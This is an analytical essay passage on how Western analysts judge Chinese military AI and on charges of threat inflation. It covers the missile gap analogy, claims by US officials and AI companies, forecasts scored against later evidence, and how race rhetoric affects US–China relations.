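War on the Rocks' *The Coming Wave* (2025) argues that a commercial wargame exposes a weakness in Chinese doctrine. The game, by Kilovolt Studios, lets players try multi-domain precision warfare from the Chinese side. Playing it may help American officers stop assuming that the PLA thinks as they do. But the weakness could come from the game's rules rather than from the PLA, whose real plans the designers presumably hadn't seen.

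Missing evidence can also lead analysts to underestimate the PLA. In 2020, Kania found no direct evidence that it had fielded an "AI weapon", but she thought its capabilities "very likely extend well beyond" what public sources could reveal. Her finding therefore doesn't prove that the PLA had no such weapon.

### What analysts recommend

Most specialists recommend grading sources by more than official rank. Dahm, who writes that the Chinese military "is not a hive mind", wants analysts to distinguish the leadership's guidance from one side of a debate. CSET recommends reading officers and defense engineers as well as national plans. But expert writing can be vague too, and Jeffrey Ding, in Shephard Media's *Insight*, calls Chinese academic writing on AI and military revolution "largely abstract and speculative".

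Forged sources may become a bigger problem. *Artificial Eyes*, a report by Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence, warns that Chinese counterintelligence could use generative AI to produce convincing false material for Western analysts to find. Analysts can guard against this by looking for further evidence that would be harder to fake. For example, if a procurement notice describes a new drone unit, they could check satellite images for its hangars.

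Analysts can also state how sure they are. Stokes (2024) began his testimony to the USCC by warning that military AI is mostly intangible, changes quickly and, in China's case, remains secret. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, writes that nobody can accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI into its current forces. Such statements are most useful when they apply to a particular claim, because a general warning at the start of a document is easily left out when a journalist quotes a single sentence.

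Heuer advised analysts to find the assumption their conclusion most depends on, then ask what would prove it wrong. He also described a CIA office that sent each draft to three analysts who covered other countries. They knew less about the subject but were less likely to share the writers' assumptions. Someone who studies the Indian army, for instance, might ask why China would want its own version of JADC2 at all.

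The other common advice is to study the PLA on its own terms. The foreword to a US Army War College study by Deveraux and Arostegui (2026) stresses the need to consider context and avoid mirror-imaging. The Taiwan News article, written by someone who attended every level of US professional military education, says that none of the schools taught an adversary's strategy competently. According to Bresnick, most Chinese commentary on military AI is available only in Chinese, and English-speaking experts have generally neglected it.

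Analysts who read Chinese still disagree. Noon and Bassler, Bresnick and Takagi all studied Chinese writing but reached different conclusions about how far the PLA trusts AI, partly because they chose different texts. Translators can also disagree about a single sentence. In the official English version of China's 2019 defense white paper, war is "evolving in form towards informationized warfare", and intelligent warfare is "on the horizon". Dahm argued that the first phrase in Chinese describes an evolution within informationized warfare, not toward it, but the ordinary reading of the Chinese grammar supports the official translation. His case is stronger on the second phrase, because the Chinese wording suggests that the first signs of intelligentized warfare have already appeared, which goes a little further than "on the horizon". Dahm printed the Chinese text beside his translation, so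 readers can check both points.

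## The China threat in arguments for US military AI, and the charge of threat inflation

Some overstated claims about Chinese AI persist because they are useful to officials who want money for a program and to companies that hope to supply it. Critics call such exaggeration threat inflation, and they have accused generals, commissions, arms companies and AI developers of it. The charge is hard to prove, because a warning that serves someone's interests may still be right.

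### Definitions and a test

Thrall and Cramer, who edited a book on threat inflation after the invasion of Iraq, define it as an effort by elites to create concern about a threat "beyond the scope and urgency that disinterested analysis would justify". Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, limits the term to people who knowingly exaggerate. When someone sincerely thinks a threat is enormous and appeals to fear so that others will act, Rosenberg calls this "threat emphasis". The distinction is fair but hard to apply, since outsiders seldom know what a speaker believed.

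The political scientist Chaim Kaufmann avoided this difficulty by looking at the claims themselves. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, gave four signs that claims have gone beyond ordinary caution, any one of which is enough:

- They go further than disinterested experts would consider plausible.
- They assume the worst about many facts that have little to do with one another.
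- They rest on a double standard that favors evidence for the worst case.
- They are circular. Officials in the George W. Bush administration, for example, cited Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that he had weapons of mass destruction, and the weapons as evidence of his intentions.

Reasoning about the PLA could be circular in the same way. An analyst could take Washington's blacklisting of a Chinese company as evidence that the company helps the PLA, then defend the blacklisting by citing the company's supposed military ties.

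A fair test of whether a claim about the China threat was inflated compares it with the evidence available at the time. Later events are a poor guide, because whether a forecast comes true depends on luck as well as care. The motives behind a claim are a reason to examine it more closely, but they can't show whether it was inflated.

### The missile gap

The standard example of an inflated threat is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, many Americans believed it was building a dangerous lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) records that in December 1957 US intelligence thought the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready for use by some point between mid-1960 and mid-1961. In February 1960 it projected 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961. In September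 1961 it estimated that there were 10 to 25, which was still slightly too high. Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, puts the true number at four, which would make the 1960 projection at least 35 times too large.

Much of this was honest error. American analysts couldn't see most of the places where the missiles might be, so they didn't take the lack of firm evidence of deployment as proof that there were none. They also expected the Soviet Union to build as many as it could, because the weapons seemed so valuable. US intelligence later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in 1958 to deploy only a few of their clumsy first ICBMs and wait for better ones. British analysts estimated the ICBM program more accurately from much the same raw intelligence, so a lower figure was possible at the time.

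Interests also played a part. The Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, often argued for higher numbers than the rest of the intelligence community, while the Army often argued for lower ones. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* says that the Air Force benefited from high estimates and Democratic politicians benefited from quoting them. John F. Kennedy, running for president in October 1960, said that the Soviet Union would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. He preferred the Air Force's figures to those the Eisenhower administration gave him. His claim was wrong, but it had some support, because the official projection was still 140 to 200 launchers when Americans voted.

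Until January 1960 the Pentagon gave Congress estimates of how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, which many people mistook for estimates of how many it probably would build. Critics then compared these with the number the United States actually planned to have. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev made things worse by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He later told his son that what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power.

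Arguments about Chinese AI have the same weaknesses. Officials warn of what China "could" do, commentators compare Chinese plans with American systems, and Chinese state media have reason to show off. Satellite photographs of the Soviet Union disproved the missile gap in 1961, because large numbers of launchers could not have been hidden. An AI gap is harder to disprove because satellites cannot photograph how well a decision support system works, so a false belief about Chinese software could last much longer than the four years of the missile gap.

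### China as a reason for American programs

American officials and commissions have cited competition with China, or with unnamed adversaries, in support of very different programs.

| Date | Decision or proposal | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | The NSCAI calls for more Pentagon spending on AI research | $8 billion a year by 2025 |
| August 2023 | The Pentagon announces Replicator, its program for cheap drones | About $1 billion over two years |
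| November 2024 | The USCC proposes a "Manhattan Project-like" program for general AI | None stated |
| July 2025 | The Pentagon signs AI contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Up to $200 million each |
| 2026 | The Pentagon requests money for AI and autonomy in 2027 | $102.5 billion |

The NSCAI, which judged that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade, recommended roughly a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI, much more money for civilian research, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. Washington tightened the export controls but didn't provide most of the military money. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, still far below the $8 billion the commission wanted.

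Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator on August 28, 2023. She wanted thousands of autonomous systems in the field within 18 to 24 months, to counter what she called China's biggest advantage, its mass of ships, missiles and people. By the August 2025 deadline, the Pentagon had reportedly received only hundreds of drones.

Hicks's argument for Replicator holds up well against the charge of threat inflation. China did have more ships and land-based missiles than the United States in 2023, and her argument didn't depend on the PLA having good AI. An American commander could want autonomous drones to sink Chinese ships even if those ships had mediocre software. Showing that a claim about Chinese AI is exaggerated would therefore defeat some arguments for American military AI but not others.

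The USCC's proposal depended much more on what China was doing with AI. In November 2024 the commission put it first among its recommendations to Congress, asking for a program named after the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commission also wanted the Pentagon to give the AI industry its highest priority rating for supplies.

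An American race to AGI makes the most sense if China is also racing, but in November 2024 there was little public evidence that it was. The heads of some Chinese companies had said they wanted to build AGI. The government's 2017 plan set a target of leading the world in AI by 2030, but it did not describe a crash program to build AGI. The commission could reasonably have warned that China might start such a program and that the United States should watch for signs of one. Its recommendation to race went further than its public evidence about China supported. It may have known more from classified briefings, or have thought that AGI was worth pursuing whatever China did.

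Later American plans have kept the language of competition. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by saying the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI, and calls for faster government purchasing, especially by the Pentagon. The Pentagon said its contracts that month would help it keep an advantage over its adversaries. Guo and Gil, technology investors who interviewed the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, for their podcast, give the same reason for GenAI.mil. The platform had more than one million users in its first 30 days, which is good evidence of quick adoption but doesn't show that China made the platform necessary, since any large organization might want a chatbot.

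### What Emil Michael said in August 2026

Michael regularly cites China when making his case. In December 2025 he said that when Chinese leaders make something a national priority, "they can dictate top down", which could "cause a lot of action" (GovCIO's *U.S. Faces New Era of AI-Driven Conflict with China*). This plausibly describes how Beijing gives orders, but it leaves out the PLA's trouble carrying them out.

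In August 2026, Michael gave an interview at an AI event that the American news site Breitbart held in Washington. RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, quoted him as saying that if the United States did not lead in this field, its military and economic superiority would be at risk. He also said that the outcome would help decide whether the American or the Chinese model of development gained the advantage. In its headline, RIA attributed to him a stronger claim, that China could overtake the United States in the technological race, but that claim does not appear in the sentence it quoted.

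In the quoted remark, Michael talks about the consequences of losing, but he doesn't estimate how likely the United States is to lose or how close China is. Somebody who thought the United States was five years ahead could say the same thing. Part of the inflation in this case therefore came from the news agency, whose government may welcome reports of American anxiety. Michael also had an interest in stressing the threat, because two months earlier senators had doubted that Congress would pass the package containing his department's entire $102.5 billion request for AI and autonomy.

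### Who makes the argument, and what they gain

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, has probably done more than any other American to spread the idea that China might win in AI. He chaired the NSCAI and then set up a private organization, the Special Competitive Studies Project, to continue its work. He has also invested in AI companies and founded a company that makes military drones. The NSCAI's 15 members included senior executives of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose those four companies to compete for cloud computing orders worth up to $9 billion.

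Transformer calls the commission "stacked with industry insiders". That is partly fair, but other members were scientists and former officials, and people who understand AI tend to work for companies that sell it. Some of the commission's advice also went against American business interests, such as tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment, which would reduce American manufacturers' sales in China.

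Defense technology companies have a more direct interest. Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, which makes Maven, has said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia will. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI, bought a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post in January 2025 telling President Trump that America must win the "AI War". Scale won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022, and Palantir has won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

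Wang also told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, which is hard to reconcile with the published estimates. Even the comparison most favorable to his claim puts China's spending on military AI in 2020 at only about twice the American figure, and private American companies spend far more on AI than Chinese ones. Wang may have meant some other category of government spending, but without a definition his figure is unsupported.

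AI developers also cite the threat from China when they seek government funding or looser rules. Transformer reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI warned US intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars from the government to compete with it. One official later concluded that the warning was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the White House on AI policy, including in its case for looser copyright rules on training data.

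The companies disagree about how to respond to the Chinese threat, and their positions usually suit their business. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, wants tighter controls on chip exports. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls misguided. Both say their policy would help the United States win. At least one must be wrong about the policy, but their disagreement is not evidence of how good Chinese AI is.

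The charge of threat inflation is harder to judge in the case of Nicolas Chaillan, the US Air Force's first chief software officer, because he was leaving the government when he spoke. He resigned in September 2021, frustrated by the slow pace of change. A month later he told the *Financial Times* that the United States had "no competing fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years" and that the contest was already over. He criticized Google's reluctance to work with the Pentagon and long American debates about AI ethics. He later said he had meant that the United States would lose if it did not wake up.

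Chaillan knew the Air Force's software well, and an official who gives up his job to complain about it deserves to be heard. But his position gave him much less insight into the PLA's software, and he would have needed that insight to judge which country was ahead. In 2023 he founded Ask Sage, which sells generative AI to government agencies, but that doesn't show what he was thinking in 2021.

Officials and suppliers often make their case together. At the Reagan National Defense Forum in December 2025, a panel on gaining an AI advantage over China put Michael and Admiral Samuel Paparo, the US commander in the Pacific, alongside the heads of C3 AI and the contractor Booz Allen and a partner at the investment firm 8VC (transcript in the Reagan Foundation's *Deterrence by Design* (2025)). Munis (2026), in *Washington and Silicon Valley have found their common enemy*, describes a similar gathering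 of executives and lawmakers in March 2026. Participants can learn a lot from each other, but nobody on a panel like December's stands to gain from pointing out that a Chinese system doesn't work.

The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* attributes threat inflation to the uneven spread of costs and benefits. A military program brings large benefits to a few companies and offices, which organize to defend it. Its cost is spread across millions of taxpayers, who each pay little and don't organize against it. Alarming claims therefore get more support than reassuring ones, even if everyone is sincere. Voters also usually punish politicians more for underestimating a threat than for overestimating it. Rosenberg gives an exception from 2012, when Barack Obama mocked Mitt Romney for calling Russia the biggest geopolitical threat to the United States.

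### What the critics have shown

Different critics support different premises of the case that the threat is inflated. Michael Swaine and the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a Washington watchdog group, write about the PLA as a whole. Roberto González, an anthropologist at San José State University, writes about technology companies and the military, including AI. Only the Transformer article is mainly about claims that China is racing the United States in AI.

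One premise of the threat-inflation charge is that American claims go beyond the evidence. In the Quincy Institute's *Threat Inflation and the Chinese Military* (2022), Swaine argues that many US assessments rely on poor evidence, hyperbole and sloppy logic. If analysts assume that China will do its worst, they no longer have to work out the threat's limits. He accepts that China is trying to weaken American influence in some areas and sometimes breaks international rules. He adds that leaders can inflate a threat even when their own agencies have assessed it fairly accurately. That seems to fit AI, since the Pentagon's 2025 report called some Chinese military AI "modest", while the stronger claims came mostly from politicians, executives and headlines.

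*China Threat Inflation and America's Nonsensical Plans* (Grazier 2022), published by POGO, gives examples that are easier to check. The Chinese navy had about 355 ships to the US Navy's 292, but less than half the total tonnage. American surface ships had more than 9,000 vertical launch cells for missiles, compared with about 1,000 on Chinese ships. Grazier concludes that China has built a mainly defensive force that would be much weaker far from home. But he also cites war games over Taiwan in which the United States lost more than 900 aircraft. A force that is "defensive" in this sense could still defeat an American attempt to defend Taiwan, so his figures are better evidence against a Chinese threat to Hawaii than against one to Taiwan.

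Neither Swaine nor Grazier offers evidence about the PLA's algorithms. An inflated count of ships doesn't mean that claims about AI are inflated too, although the same people and incentives are often involved in both.

A second premise is that the people who raise the alarm profit from it. In an earlier article for POGO, *Inflating China Threat to Balloon Pentagon Budget*, Grazier pointed out that warnings about China grew more frequent just as politicians began to discuss a flat or smaller defense budget. News stories mentioning the "Chinese military" rose 57 percent in 2020, to 15,186, and mentions in Congress rose 39 percent, to 139. He also quoted an American admiral's reaction to a new Chinese aircraft carrier: "Good on 'em. It makes the argument that carriers are important."

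The admiral's remark is good evidence of a motive. The counts are weaker evidence, because an attentive press would have published more news about the Chinese military even without a campaign for money. The PLA was growing, and 2020 was also the year of the pandemic and of deadly fighting between Chinese and Indian soldiers.

Writing for Brown University's Costs of War project in 2024, González found that the five largest military and intelligence contracts with big technology companies between 2018 and 2022 had ceilings totaling at least $53 billion. A ceiling is the most the government may spend, so the companies probably received much less. González shows that the industry has a large financial stake in military AI. To show that this stake led to false claims about China, he would also need evidence about the PLA.

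The Transformer article, based on a study with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, comes closest to supplying both. It documents the lobbying and compares the claim of a race to AGI with what Chinese leaders have published. China's AI+ Initiative does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. Chinese policymakers tend to compare AI to electricity or the steam engine. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America says it is an "open secret" in Washington that adding the word "China" to a proposal gets it done.

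This is strong evidence against the claim that the Chinese government had made a race to AGI its national strategy. The article also says that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralize computing power, but China's draft plan for a $295 billion national network of AI data centers makes that point less convincing. The argument also has little bearing on the PLA's purchases of drones and systems for submarine detection and decision support, because a country can build dangerous military AI without pursuing AGI.

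The critics also have interests. The Quincy Institute campaigns for a more restrained foreign policy, and POGO campaigns against Pentagon waste. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded think tanks that shaped the Biden administration's China policy, so its article at least criticizes some of its funder's other projects. Having an interest is not enough to discredit a claim, since almost everyone in this debate has one.

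### Replies to the charge

Defenders of early warnings can argue that people who profit from a warning may still be right. People with an interest in a conclusion also sometimes argue against it. In March 2025, two months after Wang paid for his advertisement about the AI war, he and Schmidt published a paper with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks opposing an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They warned that China might sabotage the project or build up in response.

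American officials have also underestimated China. In 2020 the Pentagon put the Chinese nuclear stockpile in the low 200s and expected it to at least double within a decade. The stockpile passed 400 two years later. In AI, Schmidt himself said in May 2024 that the United States was two or three years ahead, but by December he was saying that China had caught up remarkably in six months. A critic who counts only the exaggerated warnings would conclude that American errors are always overestimates.

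The best reply to the charge of threat inflation is that a government that waits for proof may act too late, because training engineers, building data centers and changing how an army fights can take many years. Suppose there were a one-in-five chance that China would gain a decisive military advantage through AI, and that an early American program would halve that chance. The program would lower the risk by ten percentage points, so Congress could sensibly fund it if it cost less than a tenth of the harm it might prevent, even though China would probably not gain the advantage either way.

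This argument justifies the program but not a claim that China will win. An honest advocate would say that the danger is unlikely and the program is cheap insurance against it. Advocates seldom say this, perhaps because a one-in-five risk is less persuasive than a claim that the United States is losing. Hicks complained in 2024 that the Chinese challenge was "really hard to demonstrate" to people who saw wars in Ukraine and the Middle East on the news. That year, a bipartisan commission on defense strategy urged a "call to arms" to wake the public up. Both may have been sincere, but advocates who have to frighten people into paying attention are unlikely to say much about probabilities.

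The calculation also assumes that the American program has no effect on China. If China responded with a larger program of its own, the United States would spend more on its program and get less protection from it.

### Dated forecasts, scored

Forecasts with dates are the easiest claims to check. On November 1, 2017, Schmidt told a conference in Washington that China would catch up with the United States in AI by 2020, surpass it by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030. He was summarizing China's national plan, and said that the Chinese government had stated this itself. But he urged his audience to believe it, and journalists have since quoted it as his own forecast.

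| Forecast | Due | How it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt, 2017: China will have caught up in AI | 2020 | Wrong overall, though close in research and some applications |
| Schmidt, 2017: China will be better than the US | 2025 | Wrong for the best models and computing power, right for counts of highly cited research |
| NSCAI, 2021: China could overtake the US if trends do not change | About 2031 | Open; the US still leads |
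| Chaillan, 2021: the US will have no chance against China | 2036–2041 | Open, but his claim that the contest was already over was wrong |
| Schmidt, 2024: the US is two or three years ahead | None | Too confident; he changed his mind within the year |

The best evidence on Schmidt's first date comes from his own commission, which still treated the United States as the world's leader in AI in March 2021. Evidence on the second comes from the Pentagon, which reported in December 2025 that American language models led the field. US intelligence agencies wrote in March 2026 that China "is the most capable competitor" in AI (reported in The Cipher Brief), which implies that they did not think China had already won. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official now at Stanford, also says that American companies lead but the gap is closing (Stanford HAI's *AI Reshapes Global Power*).

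Forecasts that China would take the lead by dates that have now passed were too early, but they were not absurd, because China did move from well behind to within months of the best American models. Preparing for a close rival in response to Schmidt's 2017 forecast would have been wiser than dismissing it, although preparing for a superior rival by 2025 would have been an overreaction.

All these forecasts are vague about what they measure. Schmidt didn't say whether "better" meant research, products or weapons, and Chaillan didn't say how to tell whether a country has no fighting chance. None of the forecasts includes a specific prediction about the PLA, such as how many of its ships will carry AI for air defense by a given year. Few forecasters make predictions like that, probably because they would risk being clearly wrong.

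### Does talk of a race make a race?

In an arms race, each side builds up because the other does. Paul Scharre doubts that the term fits military AI, given how small a share of the US defense budget it takes. The 2027 budget request would weaken his argument if Congress approved it. Talk of a race could still affect how Beijing understands American actions. Rosenberg argues that hostile rhetoric can add to a security dilemma by shaping how the other side interprets new weapons and deployments. A Chinese planner who might otherwise think little of a new American data center may see it as part of a plan to subdue China if the White House has said that it wants global dominance.

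There is some evidence that this happens. Chinese writing about military AI increased after the Pentagon announced its Third Offset strategy, and PLA strategists feared a "technological surprise attack". When the AI Action Plan came out in July 2025, Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who argue for safety rules. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling.

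The missile gap is an earlier case that serves as a warning. The Kennedy administration kept expanding the American missile force after learning that the gap did not exist, and in October 1961 it publicly described how far ahead the United States was. A year later Khrushchev had missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for the Soviet Union's disadvantage. President Lyndon Johnson admitted in 1967 that American guesses had been far off and that "we were building things we didn't need to build."

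American rhetoric can't explain everything the PLA does. The PLA has wanted to find and sink American aircraft carriers since the 1990s, and it would want AI for that even if no American politician mentioned a race. Chinese strategists also learned much about AI's military promise from AlphaGo, which was neither a weapon nor a threat. Milder American language would probably not lead the PLA to cancel any drones, but it might affect whether Chinese officials believe an American proposal for limits is sincere.

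Strong rhetoric can also constrain the Americans who use it. After President Harry Truman presented communism as a worldwide danger in 1947, his opponents asked why he wasn't doing more to stop it in China. In 1948 he approved aid to the Chinese Nationalists, although he had warned that it would be "pouring money down a rat hole". A president who has called Chinese AI a threat to the nation's survival could find it similarly hard to defend an agreement with Beijing. When Senator Bernie Sanders joined two Chinese scientists in calling for more international cooperation on AI in 2026, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials.

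The United States and China could still agree on some military uses of AI. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In 2026 the two governments were considering official talks about AI, and Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler argued in an article listed by CNAS (2026) that President Trump should raise military AI with Xi. They think the two sides could agree on measures to prevent accidents without putting unrealistic limits on new weapons. Such measures would be useful whichever country was ahead, because either country's autonomous drones could start a crisis by misidentifying a ship.
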